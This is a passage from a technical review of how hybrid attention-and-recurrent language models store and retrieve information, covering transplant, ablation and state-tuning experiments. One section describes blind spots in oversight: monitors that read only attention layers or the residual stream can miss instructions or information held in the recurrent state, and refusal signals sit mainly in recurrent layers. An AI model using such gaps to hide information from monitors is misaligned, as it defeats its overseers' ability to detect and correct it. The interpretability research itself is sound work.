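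A state swap that uses examples instead of instructions would test this directly. One context could show translations into French and the other translations into German. The researcher could then check whether the output language matches the context that supplied the KV cache or the one that supplied the state. If it matched the cache's context, then which memory matters would depend on how the prompt conveys the task.

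### Whether hybrids use both memories well

The division of work might also reflect what training happened to reward. Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, using realistic questions about long documents, with an average context of 84,000 tokens. As in split-prefill, they let information pass from the document to the question through attention alone, the recurrent state alone, or both. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on a mixture of question-answering tasks.

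Lee and colleagues compared standard fine-tuning with two versions that added a second training objective. In one, the model also had to answer while attention couldn't access the document, so the answer had to come through the recurrent state. The other blocked the state instead. They trained both versions for half as many steps to keep the total computation equal. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over six datasets.

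| Training | Both routes | Attention only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.2 | 20.2 | 5.1 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 34.6 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| With extra practice through the state | 38.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| With extra practice through attention | 35.6 | 28.0 | 11.3 |

The original model relied much more on attention, but it lost a third of its accuracy without the recurrent route. The scores for the two routes alone add up to 25.3%, so at least about 5% of the questions needed both. Standard fine-tuning improved only the use of attention. The same happened in a text-based game, where fine-tuning raised the success rate from 6% to 52% with attention alone and from 2.5% to 4% with the state alone.

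Extra training through the state raised the score for that route from 5% to almost 23%, so the size of the state can't explain why the original model did so badly without attention. Some of the improvement may come from adapting to attention being blocked, since the model was trained under the same condition as the test. But accuracy also rose when both routes were open, which such adaptation can't easily explain. The gains came mainly from datasets with long documents. On NarrativeQA, which has questions about stories, accuracy rose from 24.4% to 33.7%, while on DROP, which uses short passages, it fell from 48.6% to 46.9%.

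Lee and colleagues also compared types of question in the original model. With attention alone, the model kept 63% of its accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the document, but 46% when it didn't. It kept 60% on questions that required one piece of evidence and 50% on those that required several. The difference is one of degree, since attention still accounted for about half of the accuracy on the harder types. Like the false-memory tests, these results suggest that the state is more useful for general content than for exact wording.

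### Changing behaviour through the recurrent state

Researchers can also use the state to change what a model does. A recurrent layer normally starts each text with a state of zeros. In *S0 Tuning*, Young (2026) replaced the zeros in each recurrent layer with a learned starting state and left the model's weights unchanged. For Qwen3.5-4B, these states contained 12.6 million numbers, learned from about 48 correct solutions to programming problems. The model's success rate on 84 other problems rose from 48.8% to 72.2%. LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weights, reached 61.5%. In Falcon-H1-7B, the two methods performed about equally, with 71.8% for the learned states and 71.4% for LoRA.

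The starting state has to act through the whole prompt, although each token weakens it. Young found that the learned state's effect on the model's predictions had shrunk to 0.03% by the last token of the prompt. Yet in one run, 23 of the 27 problems that the model newly solved had answers that differed from the original ones at the first character. Young concludes that a small remaining bias changes the start of the answer, and the rest then develops differently.

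The prediction at the last token of the prompt determines the first character, so these two results are consistent only if the leading options were nearly tied or the small remainder was still large enough to matter. A change in the first character could also mean that the model adopted a more suitable answer format, not that it reasoned better. Results on other tasks don't settle this. Accuracy rose by 4.8 and 2.8 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems but did not rise on writing database queries. Young attributes the lack of improvement on queries to their similar openings, which leave the starting state little to influence.

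Young also trained probes at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would solve the problem. They scored up to 0.93 on the recurrent state and 0.90 on the residual stream, where 0.5 is chance. The gap is too small to show that the state contains more information than the residual stream, because each score comes from the best layer and the benchmark has only 164 problems. But the probes show that the state encodes something relevant to success before the model starts its answer.

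In the earlier work on what single tokens write to the state, Young also changed formatting in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Strengthening state features that are more active at the ends of sentences reduced the average number of line breaks in 400 tokens from 16.8 to 11.2, while strengthening random features raised it to 19.0. A similar attempt to change how often the model used capitalised words failed, probably because no feature in that layer clearly distinguished proper nouns. Researchers can change some aspects of style through the state, but they first have to find a corresponding feature.

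### Monitoring or steering attention alone

Someone who watches only a hybrid's attention layers could misjudge whether it will follow an instruction, because the model may be able to repeat the instruction without obeying it. If an operator deletes an instruction from the KV cache to save memory or cancel its effect, the model may be unable to repeat the instruction but still obey it because of the recurrent state.

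Steering involves the same choice. Adding vectors to attention heads can make Hymba and Zamba2 perform a task, but the language results suggest that editing the KV cache alone would often not change how Qwen3.5 answers. Safety behaviour may also depend on recurrence. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) found that the signal behind Zamba2-7B's refusals of harmful requests acts mainly through the output of the Mamba layers and only weakly through the attention output.

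A monitor that reads the residual stream receives the output of both kinds of layer, so its designer doesn't need to know which kind carries an instruction. But a recurrent state can hold information that isn't currently readable from the residual stream, as Wang and Reid found in Mamba-2. A monitor would have to read the state as well to detect that information.

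## Do findings from one hybrid hold for another?

The broad division of work seems to hold across hybrids, but the details often differ. Recurrent layers influenced what attention looked up in every sequential hybrid that Zeng and colleagues or Kale and colleagues tested for this effect. However, hybrids differ in which layers do this, whether the model can work without those layers, and whether it also reads facts from its recurrent state. Some of these differences appear between two sizes of the same model.

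### Moving a block from Qwen to Granite

Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0-H come from different companies and use different recurrent layers, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the Address block from one family could set the reader's query in the other. They fitted linear maps to translate between the two families, which represent the same information in different directions of the residual stream, and left both models' weights unchanged.

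First, they took the block's output at the last token in one model, translated it, and inserted it into the other model, which was reading the same dictionary with a different question. The receiver answered the donor's question in 98% of pairs when Qwen3.5-0.8B was the donor and a 1-billion-parameter Granite the receiver, and in 91% with the roles reversed. For Qwen3.5-9B and the 7-billion-parameter Granite, the figures were 99% and 83%. Transplants within one model succeeded in 92 to 100% of pairs. But the task uses only 22 keys, so a map that matched up the two models' representations of 22 words might be enough to produce these results.

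Replacing the whole block is a harder test because the donor's block must then find the requested word in the receiver's prompt. The table shows the receiver's accuracy in percent, with three controls.

| Donor and receiver | Block removed | Linear map instead of block | Donor block without recurrence | Complete donor block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B into Granite 1B | 1 | 24 | 28 | 92 |
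| Granite 1B into Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30 | 28 | 28 | 95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B into Granite 7B | 0 | 14 | 18 | 94 |
| Granite 7B into Qwen3.5-9B | 35 | 30 | 21 | 46 |

Qwen's blocks restored Granite's accuracy to 92 and 94%, while no control exceeded 28%. The donor block failed without its recurrence, so its feed-forward networks and the fitted maps can't explain the success.

The swap from the larger Granite into Qwen3.5-9B mostly failed. Granite's blocks recovered just over a quarter of the accuracy Qwen had lost through removal. Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy just after layer 19 so that later attention layers couldn't compensate, and even the intact Qwen scored only 75% there. Granite uses two Address blocks with an attention layer between them, but the researchers inserted only the blocks. They suggest that a computation spread out in this way is harder to move.

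None of the controls inserted another recurrent block from the donor. The Address block only has to carry one word across a few tokens, and other blocks might also be able to do this. The swaps therefore show that a Gated DeltaNet block can replace Granite's Mamba-2 block in this task, but not that the two families learned the same internal computation.

### One block in small Qwen models, several in large ones

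Zeng and colleagues also repeated their tests on six Qwen3.5 models, all with the same 3:1 layout. The table gives percentages averaged over three prompt formats. (On the main format alone, Qwen3.5-9B kept 100% accuracy after removal.)

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 6 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 41 | 100 |
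| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 94 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 92 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 34 | 75 |

In models with up to 9 billion parameters, a single block guides all three attention layers that find the answer. The first of these layers influences the queries of the later ones, so redirecting it also redirects them. In the two largest models, the query no longer passes from layer to layer in this way, and different blocks guide different layers. In Qwen3.5-27B, for example, transplanting one block moved the attention of layers 39 and 43 to the donor's entry, but moving the attention of layers 51 and 59 required transplanting two later blocks as well.

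This makes the mechanism easy to miss in a large model. No single block could redirect the answer in Qwen3.5-27B or 35B-A3B, so anyone who repeated the 9B experiment one block at a time might conclude that the recurrent layers don't set the query. Removing blocks from the 27B model would suggest the same conclusion, because the model still answered every question without its five Address blocks (15 of its 48 recurrent layers).

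The 35B-A3B model, a mixture of experts, has more parameters than the 27B model but depends much more on its Address blocks. Zeng and colleagues leave the comparison between dense models and mixtures of experts to future work. The number of active parameters might matter more than the total. The 35B-A3B model uses about 3 billion parameters per token, and its accuracy after removal is closer to that of the 2B model than to that of the 4B model. But only one of the six models is a mixture of experts, so this is only a hint.

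### What Kale and colleagues found in twelve models

One of the more general results comes from two-hop questions, such as finding the ball by first working out that its owner is Alice. Kale and colleagues measured how strongly the intermediate key (here, Alice) affected the answer at every layer of twelve models from nine families, including transformers, sequential hybrids and the parallel hybrid Falcon-H1. In every model, the key had its largest effect just before the layer that did most to turn it into an answer. Picking that layer at random from the attention layers at a similar depth would have produced this match in about three of the nine families.

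Each sequential hybrid spread the conversion over the equivalent of about two attention layers, while the models with attention in every layer spread it over three to eight. This is partly because the sequential hybrids have few attention layers at that depth.

Kale and colleagues included only models that answered at least 60% of the questions. This excluded both Zamba2 models and another hybrid, Bamba-9B-v2, so the pattern may not hold in hybrids that are poor at two-hop questions.

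Reading from the recurrent state after the last attention layer varied much more across the seven hybrids that Kale and colleagues tested for it, which are shown in the table. Accuracy is the percentage of test questions that the unmodified model answered correctly, choosing among seven candidates.

| Model | Recurrent layers after the last attention layer | Accuracy | Late reading found? |
|---|---|---|---|
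| Nemotron-H-8B | 5 | 68 | yes |
| Nemotron-H-47B | 5 | 94 | no |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 8 | 86 | yes |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 4 | 86 | no |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4 | 84 | yes |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 4 | 78 | yes |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 2 | 68 to 84, depending on wording | no |

RecurrentGemma's result is unsurprising because its state has no direct lookup by key. The Nemotron results are harder to explain. Nemotron-H-8B and 47B have the same type of recurrent layer and the same number of them after the last attention layer, yet exchanging two facts in the late states had no measurable effect on the 47B model. Nano-9B-v2 and Nano-12B-v2 were equally accurate, but only the 9B model used its late state, which is evidence against the idea that better models don't need a second route to the answer.

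NVIDIA made Nano-9B-v2 by pruning the 12B model and training the result to imitate a larger model's output. The pruned model reads from its late state, but its parent doesn't. Kale and colleagues conclude that neither architecture family nor pretraining data determines whether a hybrid does this. The pruned model has twice as many recurrent layers after its last attention layer as its parent, which may have given those layers more opportunity to retrieve information. However, Nemotron 3 Nano and Granite-4.0-H-Small read from their late states with only four such layers, so a long final stretch isn't necessary.

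### Where the attention layers sit

Released hybrids differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why their mechanisms differ. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* avoids this problem by comparing 340-million-parameter hybrids that differ in where the attention layers sit. The position of these layers determined whether a model could recall items from its prompt, but it hardly affected standard language-modelling scores. Two hybrids can therefore score similarly on common benchmarks even though only one has a working retrieval circuit.

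In models with attention in every layer, a probe could not detect the information to be recalled at the positions between the item and the question, but could detect it again at the last token, where the model looked it up. How closely hybrids followed this pattern depended on where their attention layers were. Some of the attention heads that the study linked to recall in the small hybrids and Olmo Hybrid 7B were found only by measuring what each head added to the answer's logit, so removing heads one at a time may miss some.

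*The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) tested recall of two-token keys in eight-layer models with zero to eight attention layers, placed either all before or all after the recurrent ones. The first attention layer made the answer much easier to decode. Long runs of recurrent layers also made it easier, but slowly. The paper's hypothesis is that attention finds the pairs within its limited window and the recurrent layers gradually supply those outside it. If so, recurrent layers may contribute more to recall in hybrids with sliding-window attention, such as RecurrentGemma, than in hybrids whose attention covers the whole prompt.

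The position of attention layers also matters when researchers convert a trained transformer into a hybrid. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, replaced most of the attention layers in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with Gated DeltaNet. To decide which attention layers to keep, they replaced all of them, then restored one at a time and measured how much closer the model's predictions came to the original's. Keeping the highest-scoring layers preserved long-context recall better than keeping evenly spaced ones. This result may not apply to Qwen3.5, because it learned its circuits with evenly spaced attention layers already in place.

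### How much attention a hybrid has

The share of attention layers also affects recall. For *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. They combined six kinds of recurrent layer with different amounts of attention, from no attention layers up to one for every three recurrent layers. In the larger models, average scores on language tasks stayed at about 0.55 to 0.57 regardless of the ratio. Scores on RULER, a long-context test, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.35 without attention. At a ratio of 3:1, most kinds of hybrid came close to or exceeded the transformer's 0.42. The smaller models recalled too little for a useful comparison.

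The recurrent layers that did best alone weren't always best in a hybrid. At 340 million parameters, Gated DeltaNet had the highest language score of the purely recurrent models, but a hybrid with HGRN-2, another layer with a matrix state, scored higher than the Gated DeltaNet hybrids. The differences were only one or two percentage points, but they are a reason to be cautious about applying findings from pure Mamba or RWKV models to hybrids, where the same layer may function differently. The study measured only benchmark scores, so it can't show what the layer does in a hybrid.

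In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared small hybrids in which every second layer used full attention and the other layers used Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2, lightning attention or sliding windows of different sizes. In models of about 217 million parameters, they limited one kind of layer at a time to roughly 2,048 tokens. Limiting full attention sharply worsened predictions that depend on distant text, whichever kind of layer it was paired with, while limiting the other layers made little difference. They also probed the last token and found that information about a planted item appeared almost entirely at full-attention layers in the middle of the model.

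Qiao and colleagues conclude that the recurrent states held little long-range information. This fits the Encode–Address circuit, since a layer that can reach back 2,048 tokens can easily carry a word from the question to the end of the prompt. But the conclusion may not hold for other hybrids. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B lost a third of its accuracy on long-document tests when information could no longer pass through its recurrent state. Half of the layers in Qiao and colleagues' models use full attention, compared with a quarter in Qwen3.5, so their recurrent layers may not have had to carry as much long-range information. Qiao and colleagues' models are also much smaller, and the two studies tested different abilities.

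Qiao and colleagues found that hybrids with different recurrent layers or window sizes differed considerably in long-context ability early in training but became similar later. Retrieval heads formed later in hybrids with larger sliding windows, probably because the window already supplied most of what the model needed to predict the next token. A researcher who compares two hybrids at different stages of training could therefore mistake a delay in learning for a difference in mechanism.

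### Retrieval heads in a converted hybrid

Findings about a transformer can help predict what a hybrid made from it will need. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for retrieval heads in Qwen3-1.7B before converting it. They replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt that contained a different answer, and measured how much this weakened the correct answer. On average, 29 of the 448 heads (6.5%) had an effect of at least 1%, while 407 had an effect of less than 0.5%. Removing a few of the most important heads destroyed most of the model's ability to find a planted item.

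The important heads were scattered, and ten layers contained critical heads alongside several that seemed dispensable. Tan and colleagues therefore chose between attention and Gated DeltaNet for each head rather than for each layer. The table shows how well the converted models found a single planted item when a quarter of the heads kept attention. Qwen3-1.7B was designed for prompts of up to 32,000 tokens.

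| Heads that kept attention | 16,000 and 32,000 tokens (%) | 64,000 to 256,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6 | 62.6 |
| Random choice across the model | 59.4 | 33.0 |
| Most important in each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 |
| Most important across the model | 98.7 | 81.7 |

The tests on the original transformer helped identify the heads the hybrid needed, but the 29 critical heads may not be enough. When Tan and colleagues kept attention in only 56 heads, one eighth of the total, accuracy at the shorter lengths fell to 81.4%. They also considered general ability when ranking the heads, so the ranking may have left out some that mattered for retrieval. Requiring at least one attention head in every layer raised accuracy to 88.7%, which suggests that the hybrid also needs some attention at depths where the retrieval test found no critical head.

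A hybrid trained from scratch has no earlier transformer to examine, so this method can't identify its retrieval heads in advance. Even in a converted model, further training can change what the heads do. In the hybrid that Bick and colleagues made from Llama, five recurrent heads became critical for dictionary lookups.

### Converted hybrids that ignore their linear attention

A model can contain recurrent components and hardly use them. In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) found this in models converted with LoLCATs, a method that replaces the full attention in each layer with two parts. Softmax attention covers a short window of recent tokens (64 in their own conversions), and linear attention covers everything before it. The researchers switched off one or both parts and measured average accuracy on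 six common benchmarks.

| Active parts | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 68.3 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| Window and linear attention | 65.5 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| Window only | 65.6 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Linear attention only | 34.8 | 33.6 | 34.0 |
| Neither | 34.4 | 34.2 | 33.9 |

Switching off linear attention made almost no difference in two models and lowered the third's score by 1.5 points. With linear attention alone, all three did about as badly as with no attention. Benfeghoul and colleagues traced the problem to a training step that compares the combined output of the window and linear attention with the original layer's output. The window can match that output well with little help, so linear attention learns little. When they instead trained linear attention to match the original output by itself, Mistral's accuracy with linear attention alone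 was 47.2% after this step, compared with 35.4% after the combined training.

These benchmarks need little information from outside the window, which is partly why the problem went unnoticed. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B averaged 71.6% on similar tests with a narrow attention window and no further training, close to the original model's 72.5%. A version converted to Gated DeltaNet with a little training scored 56.1%. Li and colleagues found that in a converted model, a 16-token window was enough for strong results on common-sense questions but not on RULER. The benchmarks therefore can't show whether the linear attention in LoLCATs models would help on longer texts.

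The result doesn't apply directly to hybrids such as Qwen3.5 or Falcon-H1, which became almost unusable when Borobia and colleagues removed their recurrence. Those models learned to use recurrence during pretraining, and Qwen3.5 has no softmax attention in its recurrent layers that could take over. The LoLCATs models show that researchers need to test whether a hybrid uses its recurrent part before interpreting what that part does. Benfeghoul and colleagues showed that training can correct the imbalance, for instance by randomly switching off the window so that linear attention has to contribute. Lee and colleagues had similar success with Qwen3.5-4B when they trained it to answer through its recurrent state alone.

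### Lightning attention, Kimi Linear and the largest hybrids

The evidence about lightning attention is thin and partly contradictory. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested RetNet, which uses the same update rule as lightning attention, with a state that decays at a fixed rate. They report almost no recall from RetNet hybrids, despite the full-attention layers, and attribute this to the fixed decay. In Tan and colleagues' comparison of converted models, however, hybrids that alternated lightning and full-attention layers retrieved 86 to 89% of single planted items at the shorter lengths, compared with 48 to 59% for hybrids with Gated DeltaNet layers. The RetNet hybrids were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, while the converted models started with weights from Qwen3-1.7B and were trained on about 2 billion. The converted models also handled token positions differently. Either result could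 therefore reflect the training method more than the decay rule.

Qiao and colleagues intervened on small lightning hybrids, which relied on full attention for distant text, as the other hybrids did. But they didn't test whether the lightning layers help set attention's query. A lightning head with slow decay could carry a requested word for a few tokens, but it can't adjust its decay to keep that word and discard others. A lightning hybrid might therefore need a different solution from Qwen3.5's. Transplanting lightning states between two prompts with different questions would show whether those states carry the request.

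Kimi Linear differs from Qwen3.5 in both kinds of layer. Its recurrent layers use Kimi Delta Attention. Its attention layers, according to *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores a compressed vector for each token and derives the keys and values from it. The attention heads still have patterns that researchers can inspect, so the existing tests should need only small changes. But neither Zeng and colleagues nor Kale and colleagues tested Kimi Linear or MiniMax-01, and the removal and state-swap experiments by Bick, Michalak, Afendulev and their co-authors did not include them either.

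The experiments also covered only models much smaller than the largest hybrids. Zeng and colleagues tested up to 35 billion parameters and Kale and colleagues up to 47 billion, while the largest Qwen3.5 has 397 billion and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The results so far give little basis for extrapolating to these sizes, since the number of Address blocks changed between 9 and 27 billion parameters, and late reading was present in Nemotron-H at 8 billion but absent at 47 billion. The largest Qwen3.5 has 60 layers, close to the 27B model's 64, so a transplant that covers several blocks at once would be a practical first experiment. Because the largest Qwen3.5 is a mixture of experts, like the 35B-A3B model, it may depend more on its Address blocks than the 27B model does.

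### Models whose design is secret

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a proprietary model has recurrent layers. Tests through a chat interface are unlikely to reveal this, because a hybrid with a few good retrieval heads can copy text and look up distant items much like a transformer.

If a company confirmed that its model was a hybrid, it would be reasonable to expect exact retrieval to depend heavily on attention. Researchers have found this with several kinds of recurrent layer, in models trained from scratch and in converted ones. It would also be reasonable to look for recurrent layers that influence attention's queries, although that evidence comes from fewer designs. It wouldn't be safe to assume that one particular block sets the query, that the model can do without that block, or that the late recurrent layers never retrieve facts themselves.

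A published relative of a proprietary model would not settle these questions either. Nano-9B-v2 comes directly from Nano-12B-v2, but the two differ in whether they read from their late states. An open model from the same company could suggest which experiments to run, but someone with access to the proprietary model would have to run them.
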